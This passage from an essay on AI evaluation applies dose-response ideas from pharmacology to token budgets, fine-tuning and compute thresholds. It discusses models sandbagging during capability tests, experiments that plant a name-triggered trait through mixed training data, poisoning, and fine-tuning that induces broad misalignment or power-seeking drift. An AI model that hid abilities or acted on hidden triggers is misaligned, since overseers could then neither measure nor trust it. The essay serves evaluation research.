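That condition is hard to check. The password-lock paper warns that results depend on how well the researchers locked the model, and that naturally hidden abilities may behave differently. Redwood also notes that researchers can build a control only for a level of performance they have already observed, and that a capable model might sandbag during the control too. Because a locked model has the ability from the start, testing it can't show how much data a model without the ability would need to learn it.

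For test-time compute, a stronger model can serve as a control on the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with better defenses than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, both models solved it in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The successes show that an AI agent can solve the network, so Sol's failure is more informative than it would be alone. But they don't show whether Sol would have succeeded with more tokens.

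### What a negative result should report

To make a negative result informative, an evaluator should report the score at each budget, whether the score had leveled off, and whether a positive control succeeded with the same method and budget.

| Score as the budget grows | Positive control | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Still rising | Succeeds | The score is a lower bound |
| Levels off above zero | Succeeds | The model probably can't do much better with this method |
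| Stays at zero | Succeeds | The model may lack the ability, or the task may need a larger budget |
| Any | Fails | The method or budget may be too weak to bring out the ability |

It also helps to record why each run ended. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise by government testers, recommends that evaluators ask how often the token limit caused a failure. A run that reaches its limit is like a patient who leaves a trial before recovering, because researchers know only that the patient had not recovered by then. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies statistical methods for censored data to AI agents.

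Suppose that out of ten runs, four succeed, three stop early without succeeding and three reach the token limit. The success rate at this budget is 40%. If the runs that stopped early would have failed at any budget, the success rate with unlimited tokens could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

### Paying for large budgets

Tests like these can be expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, a little under $2 each. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,550 per model, and raising the limit tenfold could cost up to ten times as much. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage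 points, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the budget again.

It might be possible to predict the results of large runs from small ones. AISI is working on this but lists it as an open question. The simplest approach is to extrapolate the dose-response curve, though early results are often not enough to identify its ceiling.

Existing tools solve easier problems. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a program that stops repeating a test once the estimated score is precise enough. It saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs on benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, which would free money for longer runs, but it doesn't shorten the runs themselves. The paper behind it, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), warns that the program's uncertainty ranges may be too narrow when the success rate is close to 0%, where many tests for dangerous capabilities start. The program requires more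 data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

*EarlyEval* (2026) shortens individual runs by predicting how they will end. On three agent benchmarks, it used far fewer tokens while closely preserving each agent's original score. If that score was too low because the original budget was too small, the prediction would be too low as well.

Forecasting beyond the tested budget also requires knowing why success falls on longer tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examines a claim that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Results from many different tasks can't show this, because a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even if the risk of failure within each task is constant. To learn whether an agent still working after 10 million tokens is likely to finish, an evaluator would do better to run the same task many times.

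AISI could test such forecasts on its existing 50-million-token runs. Its researchers could hide everything after the first 2.5 million tokens, predict which tasks the models would later solve, and count how many of the late successes they had predicted.

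## Whether more always produces more

Hill and probit curves rise with dose and never fall. An evaluator who trusts such a curve can test a large dose, see no effect, and conclude that smaller doses are harmless too. This reasoning fails if the response rises and then falls. Some fine-tuning experiments have produced curves that do this, though most measured a behavior, such as which language the model answers in, rather than a dangerous capability.

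### Rising and falling curves in pharmacology

Some responses in pharmacology also rise and fall, so finding one in AI doesn't invalidate the comparison with drugs. In *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses*, an assessment for the European Food Safety Authority, More, Benford and colleagues (2021) call a response non-monotonic if the slope of its curve changes sign within the tested range. For example, too little of a vitamin causes deficiency and too much is toxic, so the curve for harm is U-shaped. That curve combines two processes, each of which changes in only one direction as the dose rises.

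A single drug can also produce a bell-shaped curve. PROTACs are drugs that bind a target protein at one end and an enzyme at the other, which leads the cell to destroy the target. Guzzetti and Morentin Gutierrez (2023), in *An integrated modelling approach for targeted degradation*, explain that as the drug's concentration rises, the number of pairs (drug and target, or drug and enzyme) only rises, but the number of complexes containing all three can fall. At high concentrations, most targets and most enzymes are bound to separate drug molecules, so few are linked by the same one.

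In a simplified case where complexes are rare and binding at one end of the drug doesn't affect the other, the number of complexes is proportional to the share of targets carrying the drug times the share of enzymes still free. The table assumes that at a concentration of 10, the drug occupies half of the targets and half of the enzymes.

| Drug concentration | Targets carrying the drug | Enzymes still free | Product |
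|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 91% | 8% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 100 | 91% | 9% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

Drug designers have to work around this. *Targeting protein degradation strategies in drug discovery* (2026) recommends changing the molecule or the enzyme it recruits instead of simply raising the concentration.

Many apparent reversals are errors, however. More and colleagues describe a review of 179 animal data sets that had shown signs of a reversal, each with at least five dose groups. The reviewers applied six checks, including whether random variation or one outlying dose group could explain the shape. Only 10 data sets passed all six, and in most of the others a single outlying group was the likely cause.

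Toxicologists have argued for decades about hormesis, in which a poison stimulates an organism at low doses and harms it at high ones. *Hormesis* (2026), a review of aloe extracts, puts the peak stimulation at 30% to 60% above untreated controls, so a small experiment could easily miss the effect or mistake random variation for it. *Ad hoc and Fast Forward* (2009) disputes the claim that hormesis is the most common dose-response pattern.

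### Training data that works only when diluted

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding ordinary data to a fine-tuning set can strengthen the effect of the examples that carry a trait. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer everything in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from text written by a copy of itself, even if the text seems unrelated to the trait. Another copy, without the German instruction, continued lists for users with other names or no name. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on these lists and asked it ordinary questions.

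After training on 5,000 of Michael's lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 of the clean lists, it answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name Michael and to none of the others.

Longer training doesn't explain the change. Training on the same 5,000 lists for as many steps still produced no German, and training on 100,000 of Michael's lists without clean ones produced at most 4%. The contrast between the two kinds of list was essential, because German disappeared when the researchers removed the names from every example or replaced the clean lists with general instructions.

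The effect doesn't require a model to learn from a copy of itself. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 exchanges in which Michael asked for a bird and got an outdated bird name. About 8% of the model's later replies to Michael sounded like the 19th century. When they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names still in use, the share rose to 72%. That figure is probably too high, because the model that scored the replies was lenient. A human reader checked 220 replies that the scorer had counted as 19th-century, all from a different model, and found a coherent 19th-century voice in only 56%.

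When the total amount of data is fixed, the German rate rises and then falls as the share of Michael's number lists grows. With 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% when none were Michael's, 59% when 30% were, and 0% when all were. A separate set of runs peaked at 46%, when 35% of the lists were Michael's. The height and position of the peak are therefore uncertain, but a single odd dose group does not explain the rise and fall.

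### Why contrast helps

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression model. Each of Michael's lists contains both the number task and the name, and either could account for the German trait. Training on these lists alone can't separate them. Fine-tuning favors small changes to the model, and linking German to the task takes a smaller change because the task is much more prominent in each example than the name. Ordinary questions don't contain the task, so the German never appears. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation.

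In their formula, the share of the trait that the model links to the name is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

Here n_p is the number of special examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how well the clean examples match the special ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. The table uses the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with q = 1.

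| Special examples | Clean examples | Share of the trait linked to the name |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| 15,000 | 15,000 | 83% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 3% |

In this formula, adding either kind of example always strengthens the link. The response peaks at an intermediate share only because, with a fixed total, every extra special example replaces a clean one. Similarly, when chemists mix two molecules that bind to each other and keep the total constant, the number of bound pairs is highest at an intermediate mixture, even though adding more of either molecule would never reduce it.

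The formula may also explain why Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents was enough at every model size. Once clean examples are plentiful, adding more barely changes L, which then depends mainly on the number of special examples.

The formula is only a rough quantitative model. With q = 1, it puts the peak at a 50% share. The observed peaks at 30% and 35% would require a q of about 0.2 or 0.3, which seems low for clean lists so similar to Michael's.

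The formula also can't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, learned the trait from Michael's lists alone once it had enough of them. Its best German rate during training averaged 6% with 30,000 lists, 26% with 50,000, 52% with 75,000 and 76% with 100,000, and it reached 100% with 200,000. This is an ordinary rising dose-response curve. When the training data also included 27,000 clean lists, 3,000 of Michael's were enough for 43%. By interpolation, reaching that rate with Michael's lists alone would take about 65,000 of them. In pharmacological terms, the clean lists made Michael's about 20 times as potent.

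Qwen3-8B's German rate also rose when the researchers kept 100,000 clean lists and varied only the number of Michael's lists. The rate was 0% with 400 of his lists, 18% with 500, 33% with 650, 70% with 1,500 and 72% with 5,000.

Extra clean data did not always help. When the training data included 500 of Michael's lists, the best German rate averaged 17% with 25,000 clean lists and 1% with 200,000, though each average comes from just two runs. The model trained on 128 examples at a time, so with 200,000 clean lists, the average batch contained less than one of Michael's. In an experiment with a harmful trait, the trait's rate was 70% with a smaller training set and 26% with a set that had more of both kinds of example. The formula predicts a rise in both cases.

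### A threshold that depends on the measurement

The shape of a curve can also depend on how researchers measure the response. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026), who teaches at Stanford and is not the Anthropic scientist mentioned earlier, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-9B on answers to 6,000 medical questions. The dose was the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The rest were correct, and the total number of answers stayed the same.

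The response was how often the model declined offers of more resources, access or autonomy than its task required, across 180 prompts. Kaplan compared each model with one fine-tuned only on correct advice, first with reasoning before the answer and then without it. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Harmful share | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning on, if only the ceiling mattered |
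|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4.7 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| 50% | −15.0 | −0.9 | −5.2 |
| 75% | −30.4 | −1.2 | −12.4 |
| 90% | −36.1 | −8.7 | −15.7 |
| 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 | −20.4 |

An evaluator who tested only with reasoning on would report a threshold between 75% and 90%. With reasoning off, the same models shifted steadily, with no threshold. Kaplan also measured the models' internal activity along a direction associated with power-seeking. At a 75% share, the activity had already moved 71% as far along that direction as it did at 100%.

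Part of the difference is a ceiling effect. With reasoning on, the model fine-tuned on correct advice declined 97% of the time, so close to 100% that a small shift is hard to see. The last column estimates this effect by taking the change in the odds of declining with reasoning off and applying it to the 97% starting rate. If the ceiling were the only cause, the rate would still have dropped by about 12 points at a 75% share, and the test could detect a drop of about 3 points. The observed drop was 1.2 points, so reasoning must have suppressed most of the change.

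In a separate experiment at the 75% share, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the shift from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots seemed to reduce it too, from 23 points to 15, though Kaplan is less sure of this result. One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. There was little sign that the model was hiding bad intentions, since less than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable answer.

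For a dangerous capability, the error could be in the opposite direction. Reasoning usually helps a model with difficult tasks, so a test without it would probably overestimate the threshold. In both cases, a threshold dose means little unless the evaluator also reports the reasoning setting.

### Four datasets are not four doses

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes one result as a non-monotone dose-response. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-32B on each of four harmful datasets and rated how openly harmful each dataset's text was. They then counted the models' coherent but misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

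| Dataset | Rated explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Advice on extreme sports | 66.1 | 6.4% |

The rate rises and then falls, but each row is a different dataset rather than a different amount of the same one. A pharmacologist could give patients a standard dose of four drugs, rank the drugs by bitterness, and find that the second most bitter works less well than the third. This would show that bitterness doesn't determine how well a drug works, but not what happens when a patient takes more of one drug. Drake and Eberstadt similarly conclude that explicitness doesn't control the response. That conclusion is reasonable, although it rests on four datasets and one training run per version of the model.

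Varying the share of harmful examples within one dataset would properly test the effect of dose. Drake and Eberstadt cite such an experiment on GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues, in which code had to be about 75% incorrect to cause broad misalignment, but health advice only about 25%. The two kinds of data differ in potency, as two drugs do, but misalignment could still rise with the share of incorrect examples in each.

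Drake and Eberstadt also varied a true dose, the strength of activation steering toward misalignment. Misaligned answers became more common as the strength increased, but at high strengths the model stopped writing coherently. Incoherent answers don't count as misaligned, so the misaligned share of all answers can fall even while the misaligned share of coherent answers rises. If the coherent share drops from 90% to 30% while the misaligned share of coherent answers rises from 10% to 20%, the misaligned share of all answers falls from 9% to 6%. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting the coherent share and the misaligned share of coherent answers separately.

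In one experiment, Drake and Eberstadt found that a larger input produced a smaller effect. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code with LoRA and varied its rank, which sets how many parameters the method trains. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, while the model wrote insecure code somewhat more often. They suggest that fine-tuning with few parameters relies on a general tendency to misbehave that the model already has, while fine-tuning with more can teach the narrow task separately. Each rank had only one run, and smaller models in the same family showed no such pattern, but the result suggests that a larger dose may strengthen the trained skill while weakening a side effect.

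### Which results break the model

Jerry Kaplan's threshold and the ranking of datasets are compatible with rising dose-response curves. The threshold requires a clearer definition of the response, and the ranking requires a clearer definition of the dose.

Clarke and colleagues' results are more damaging. The number of Michael's lists is a proper dose, but nobody can predict its effect without knowing what else is in the training data. Pharmacologists already have methods for studying two drugs together, and treating clean data as a second dose fixes much of the problem. But this doesn't fix the cases in which adding clean data, or more of both kinds, weakened the response. If those reversals and the effect of LoRA rank hold up in further runs, a Hill curve is the wrong shape for them.

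It is less clear how much of this applies to dangerous capabilities. Qwen3-8B could already write German before the experiment, and fine-tuning changed only when it did so. This is closer to eliciting an ability than to teaching one, so the results are most relevant to fine-tuning that might bring out a hidden ability. They give little reason to expect that more training on a skill would make a model worse at it. Average scores sometimes fall as models grow, but on Zhao and colleagues' counting task they fell because fewer training runs succeeded.

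A developer who wants to know what a dataset will do to a model should therefore test it at several shares, mixed with the other data they plan to use. Testing only the undiluted dataset can miss an effect, even though it seems to be the largest dose. Qwen3-8B had a German rate of 0% after training on 30,000 of Michael's lists, but 59% after training on 9,000 of them mixed with 21,000 clean lists.

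## Whether a safe amount of compute or fine-tuning can be set

To set a limit for a chemical, toxicologists usually find a dose that seems harmless to animals and divide it by a safety margin, most often 100. Lawmakers face a similar problem when they decide how much training compute should trigger extra scrutiny, as do AI companies when they decide how much stronger a model can get before they test it again. AI has no standard safety margin. Anthropic once published a margin of its own but has withdrawn it.

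### How toxicologists set a limit

The traditional starting point for setting a safe dose is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose in a study at which researchers find no significant harm compared with untreated animals. It is always one of the doses they tested, and it depends on how many animals they used.

Suppose no untreated animals fall ill. With 10 animals per group, a standard one-sided test finds significant harm only if at least four treated animals fall ill. With 50 per group, five are enough. A dose that harms 20% of animals would therefore go undetected 88% of the time in the small study and 2% in the large one. As a result, smaller studies tend to set higher limits for a safe dose.

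To set a limit for people from animal data, toxicologists usually divide the NOAEL by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the test species, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. If the NOAEL is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight per day, the limit is 5/100 = 0.05 mg/kg per day, or 3 mg a day for someone who weighs 60 kg. They may divide further if the study was short or if even the lowest dose caused harm. If they have measured how differently animals and people clear the chemical, they can use that measurement to replace part of the first factor of 10.

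The benchmark dose is a newer starting point that uses the whole dose-response curve. Toxicologists choose a small response, such as harm to an extra 10% of animals, and find the dose at which the fitted curve reaches it. For a Hill curve with no harm at zero dose, a midpoint of 20 mg/kg and a coefficient of 2, the benchmark dose is 20 · (0.1/0.9)^(1/2) = 6.7 mg/kg. They base the limit on the lower end of the benchmark dose's confidence interval. A small study leads to a stricter limit because its interval is wide, which gives companies a reason to pay for better data.

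An AI evaluator could also calculate a benchmark dose, such as the number of tokens at which a model completes 10% of a set of hacking tasks. The calculation needs some successes, because a curve fitted only to failures can't locate the 10% point. For a token curve, evaluators can get successes by giving the model more tokens in a secure environment, but for a curve of pretraining compute, they would have to train a model that has the dangerous capability.

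### Whether any dose is harmless

Toxicologists disagree about whether every poison has a dose with no effect. For most chemicals, regulators assume such a dose exists, since the body can repair a little damage. For radiation and chemicals that damage DNA, many regulators assume that the risk is proportional to the dose, however small, because a single mutated cell could start a cancer. Critics reply that cells repair most such damage. Defenders of the assumption also argue that if a chemical adds to a process that already causes some cancers, even a tiny dose will cause a few more.

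Experiments can hardly settle whether a safe amount can be set. In the 1970s, US government researchers gave a carcinogen to about 24,000 mice to measure risks near 1%. Liver tumors increased almost linearly with dose, while bladder tumors seemed to have a threshold.

The choice of assumption can change the safe dose a thousandfold. Suppose 5 mg/kg is the lower bound on the dose that causes cancer in an extra 10% of animals. Dividing it by 100 gives 0.05 mg/kg, while a straight line from that point to zero risk at zero dose gives a one-in-a-million risk at 0.00005 mg/kg.

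Zhao and colleagues found something like a true threshold in AI, a model size below which every training run failed at addition. But they found it for one small task and one training recipe. If a capability appears in some runs and not others by chance, someone has to choose an acceptable probability of it appearing, rather than a safe amount of compute or fine-tuning.

Other industries already set limits on how often dangerous failures may happen. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. They want AI companies to define similar limits but think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. One reason is that confirming a very low probability takes many trials. To establish with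 95% confidence that fewer than one training run in a million produces a dangerous capability, a developer would need about three million runs without it.

### Compute thresholds in law

Laws on advanced AI mostly use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft, as Koessler and colleagues describe. Training compute includes any fine-tuning the provider does before release. Providers can argue that their model is an exception, and the European Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold or change the threshold as algorithms improve.

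The corresponding number in the US is 10^26 operations. A 2023 executive order used it until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, passed later that year, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used the same number along with a minimum compute cost of $100 million. It also covered models trained to imitate a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million, since a much smaller dose of compute may be enough once a stronger model exists.

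The EU also has a threshold for fine-tuning. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold identifies companies that do a lot of new training, but it would miss nearly all the fine-tuning that matters in the experiments on removed knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi restored their largest model's ability to predict medical text with about one ten-thousandth as many tokens as its pretraining had used, and the EU's one-third is roughly 3,300 times that fraction.

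A smaller fraction may not be safe either, because the effect of fine-tuning depends so much on the data. Nobody can enforce a limit on people who have downloaded a model's weights. But a company that offers fine-tuning as a service can test each modified model before the customer uses it.

### What a compute threshold is good for

Koessler and colleagues defend compute thresholds, but only as an initial filter to pick out models that need closer attention. Compute is relatively easy to measure, and developers can estimate it before a training run starts, when there is no model to test. But it is a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, so Koessler and colleagues would use capability tests to decide whether a company needs more safeguards before going ahead.

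In AI biosafety, companies already use capability thresholds more than any other kind, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Capability tracks risk better than compute does and is easier to measure than risk itself. A model typically crosses the threshold if it would significantly help people with little scientific training make a biological weapon. "Significantly" still has no agreed meaning, so companies have to use their judgment.

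A compute threshold fails even as a filter if dangerous models fall below it. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so they apparently fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, although some of them advanced the frontier. If the compute needed for a capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when the US executive order set that threshold, would need about 5 × 10^23 FLOP three years later.

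backslashN argues that this is bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. One such proposal, called Plan A, would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster powerful enough to exploit them. That assumption weakens as the necessary cluster shrinks.

Counts of training compute also leave out what happens after release. A user who gives a model twenty times as many tokens can greatly change what it achieves without changing its legal status.

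A limit on pretraining loss would handle algorithmic progress better than a limit on compute, because a more efficient method lowers the loss and brings the developer closer to the limit. Under the OpenAI proposal discussed by Anthropic's Kaplan, each company would promise not to cross such a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The companies would still need other measurements to cover reinforcement learning.

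### What replaced the companies' fixed intervals

AI companies once tied their testing to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for how efficiently it is used, so a run that is twice as efficient counts double. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now use other triggers for testing.

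| Company | Earlier interval between tests | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute or three months (2023), later fourfold or six months (2024) | A report on risks every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Before a new frontier model's first external release, and after later changes that could undermine the case for its safety |
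| OpenAI | Twofold effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | Before each covered deployment, including major changes such as releasing the weights |

Anthropic said it made its changes in 2024 partly because testing every three months had pushed its teams toward frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. It also said it dropped a sixfold safety buffer between current models and dangerous capabilities because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to establish how large the buffer should be. Under the current policy, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks in certain areas than those it has already analyzed publicly.

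A calendar interval still implies a multiple of effective compute. Anthropic's policy gives an example where compute and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold in a year and threefold in six months. If efficiency instead grew sixfold a year, which is closer to the estimate by Ho and colleagues, the six-month rise would be about fourfold. The policy also considers AI systems doubling the rate of progress. In the example, effective compute would then grow 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months. The calendar would be a poor guide at that rate, and the extra analyses would have to detect most of the change.

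Google DeepMind's solution is an alert threshold, meant to warn that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next assessment. The company already used this idea in version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025. If progress speeds up, it can test more often or change the threshold.

If a capability follows a Hill curve, we can calculate how low the alert has to be. Multiplying effective compute by m multiplies the ratio of gain achieved to gain remaining by m^n. For the table, we assume that a model becomes critical at half its full gain.

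| Growth before the next test | Alert level if n = 1 | Alert level if n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 33% | 20% |
| 4-fold | 20% | 5.9% |
| 6-fold | 14% | 2.7% |
| 9-fold | 10% | 1.2% |
| 100-fold | 1% | 0.01% |

With n = 2 and ninefold growth, the alert would have to go off at 1.2% of the full gain. If that meant a 1.2% success rate, a test with 60 attempts would produce no successes about half the time. Longer intervals therefore require much larger tests. The evaluator also has to know the ceiling and the slope.

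Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, doubt that anyone can justify such a buffer. Companies look for precursor capabilities, which should appear in weaker models before the dangerous ones do. But both could appear together if they depend on the same underlying change, and nobody has a method for predicting how much compute separates them. They want regulators to make developers state and justify assumptions such as this buffer, and to halt development when the justification is inadequate, as by their account it is today.

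OpenAI acknowledges part of the problem in its framework, which treats any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described a more cautious way to scale up. After a security incident and early signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested at smaller scales. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

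Drug developers similarly start the first human trials with a low dose and raise it only after checking the volunteers. OpenAI's reasons for the hold did not include a compute limit. The company also promised to revise its framework.

### How far test results lag behind

Even frequent testing can miss a capability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* models this by placing all dangers on a single scale from 0 to 10. A model's true level is y, and evaluators take the highest level at which any test succeeds as their estimate, ŷ. The tests never give false positives, so the estimate is always a lower bound. The probability that it is no higher than some level x is

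P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ₓʸ r(u) du)

Here r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u, which is high where evaluators have many good tests. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate eventually trails the true level by 1/k on average. The probability that evaluators have noticed a model crossing the threshold y* is

P(detected) = 1 − exp(−k · (y − y*))

The paper compares two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, with the threshold at level 5. Its published results imply sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. It then considers the case where evaluators have few tests for the greatest dangers, so sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6. The table gives the chance of detection calculated from these numbers.

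| True level beyond the threshold | k = 2 | k = 0.5 | k = 2, few tests above level 6 | k = 0.5, few tests above level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 39% | 86% | 39% |
| 2 | 98% | 63% | 88% | 45% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 92% | 91% | 59% |

With the weaker tests and few of them above level 6, evaluators have a 41% chance of never noticing the threshold crossing, even when the true level reaches the top of the scale. Moving the threshold into the poorly tested region raises that chance to more than 80%. If evaluators make the opposite mistake and build good tests only for great dangers, they badly underestimate weaker models and may have little time to prepare once they notice the crossing.

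The formula also implies that evaluators can be 95% sure of noticing a crossing before the true level has risen by d only if d is at least 3/k. This safety margin is 1.5 levels for the strong tests and 6 levels, more than half of the scale, for the weak ones. A warning threshold set 6 levels below real danger would flag many harmless models.

Nobody can yet apply this formula to real tests, because their sensitivities are unknown and the levels have no natural unit. The model also assumes that more severe dangers are always harder to achieve, and it leaves out how companies respond to a warning. The paper points out that a company under deadline pressure may explain away a positive result, in which case a short lag in detection would not help. Still, the model shows that a margin has to depend on test quality as well as the speed of progress.

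### How large a margin the evidence supports

Successful forecasts so far reach about two to four times the compute used to fit them. They support a retesting interval of about that size if the developer keeps the same training method and measures the same kind of skill. The low end is safer because forecasts for two of Snell and colleagues' four tasks worked only up to about twice the compute. Anthropic's old fourfold interval was near the upper limit of what anyone has demonstrated, and Google DeepMind's sixfold interval was beyond it.

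Being able to forecast the effect of a fourfold increase doesn't make the increase safe. If the forecast puts the next model above the dangerous level, the developer should stop well before reaching that level. The evidence supports a spacing between tests, which is different from the safety margin a toxicologist sets between a harmless dose and a legal limit.

Token budgets need separate treatment, and testing at the largest budget a serious attacker could afford is better than guessing a multiplier. On AISI's cyber tasks, a twentyfold larger budget raised the estimated time horizon about sevenfold, from 2 hours to 14. An evaluator who had measured 2 hours and applied a fourfold safety margin would have expected at most 8 hours.

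A compute limit set with toxicology's safety factor of 100 could be out of date within a year or two. Better elicitation can have the same effect as 5 to 20 times as much training compute, and a year of algorithmic progress may add another factor of 6. Together they give a factor of 30 to 120, a range that includes 100, but a second year of progress raises it to 180 to 720. This calculation is rough and may count some improvements twice. Chemical limits can last for decades because human bodies change little in that time.

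Toxicologists can also check their two factors of 10 against many chemicals for which they have data on both animals and people. The closest AI counterpart to the factor for species would relate results in small models to results in large ones, but so far no single factor fits. Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size, while the fine-tuning needed to overcome Glarou and Jaggi's suppression grew more than fivefold as their models got larger. The counterpart to the factor for individuals would cover variation between training runs, which nobody has measured in frontier models.

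The protection that a factor of 100 provides also depends on the slope of the curve. A dose 100 times smaller than the midpoint dose produces 0.01% of the full gain if the Hill coefficient is 2, but 5% if it is 0.64, the rough estimate for training a few random parameters. Toxicology has the same problem, but its limits are based on experience with many similar substances.

A regulator could still divide 10^26 by 100 and require developers to report every run above 10^24 FLOP. That threshold would determine how many models the regulator examines, but it would give no assurance that a model below it was harmless. A developer who plans to double the compute of a well-tested run can make a reasonable forecast and check it partway through training, but a run 100 times larger needs several rounds of testing at sizes in between.
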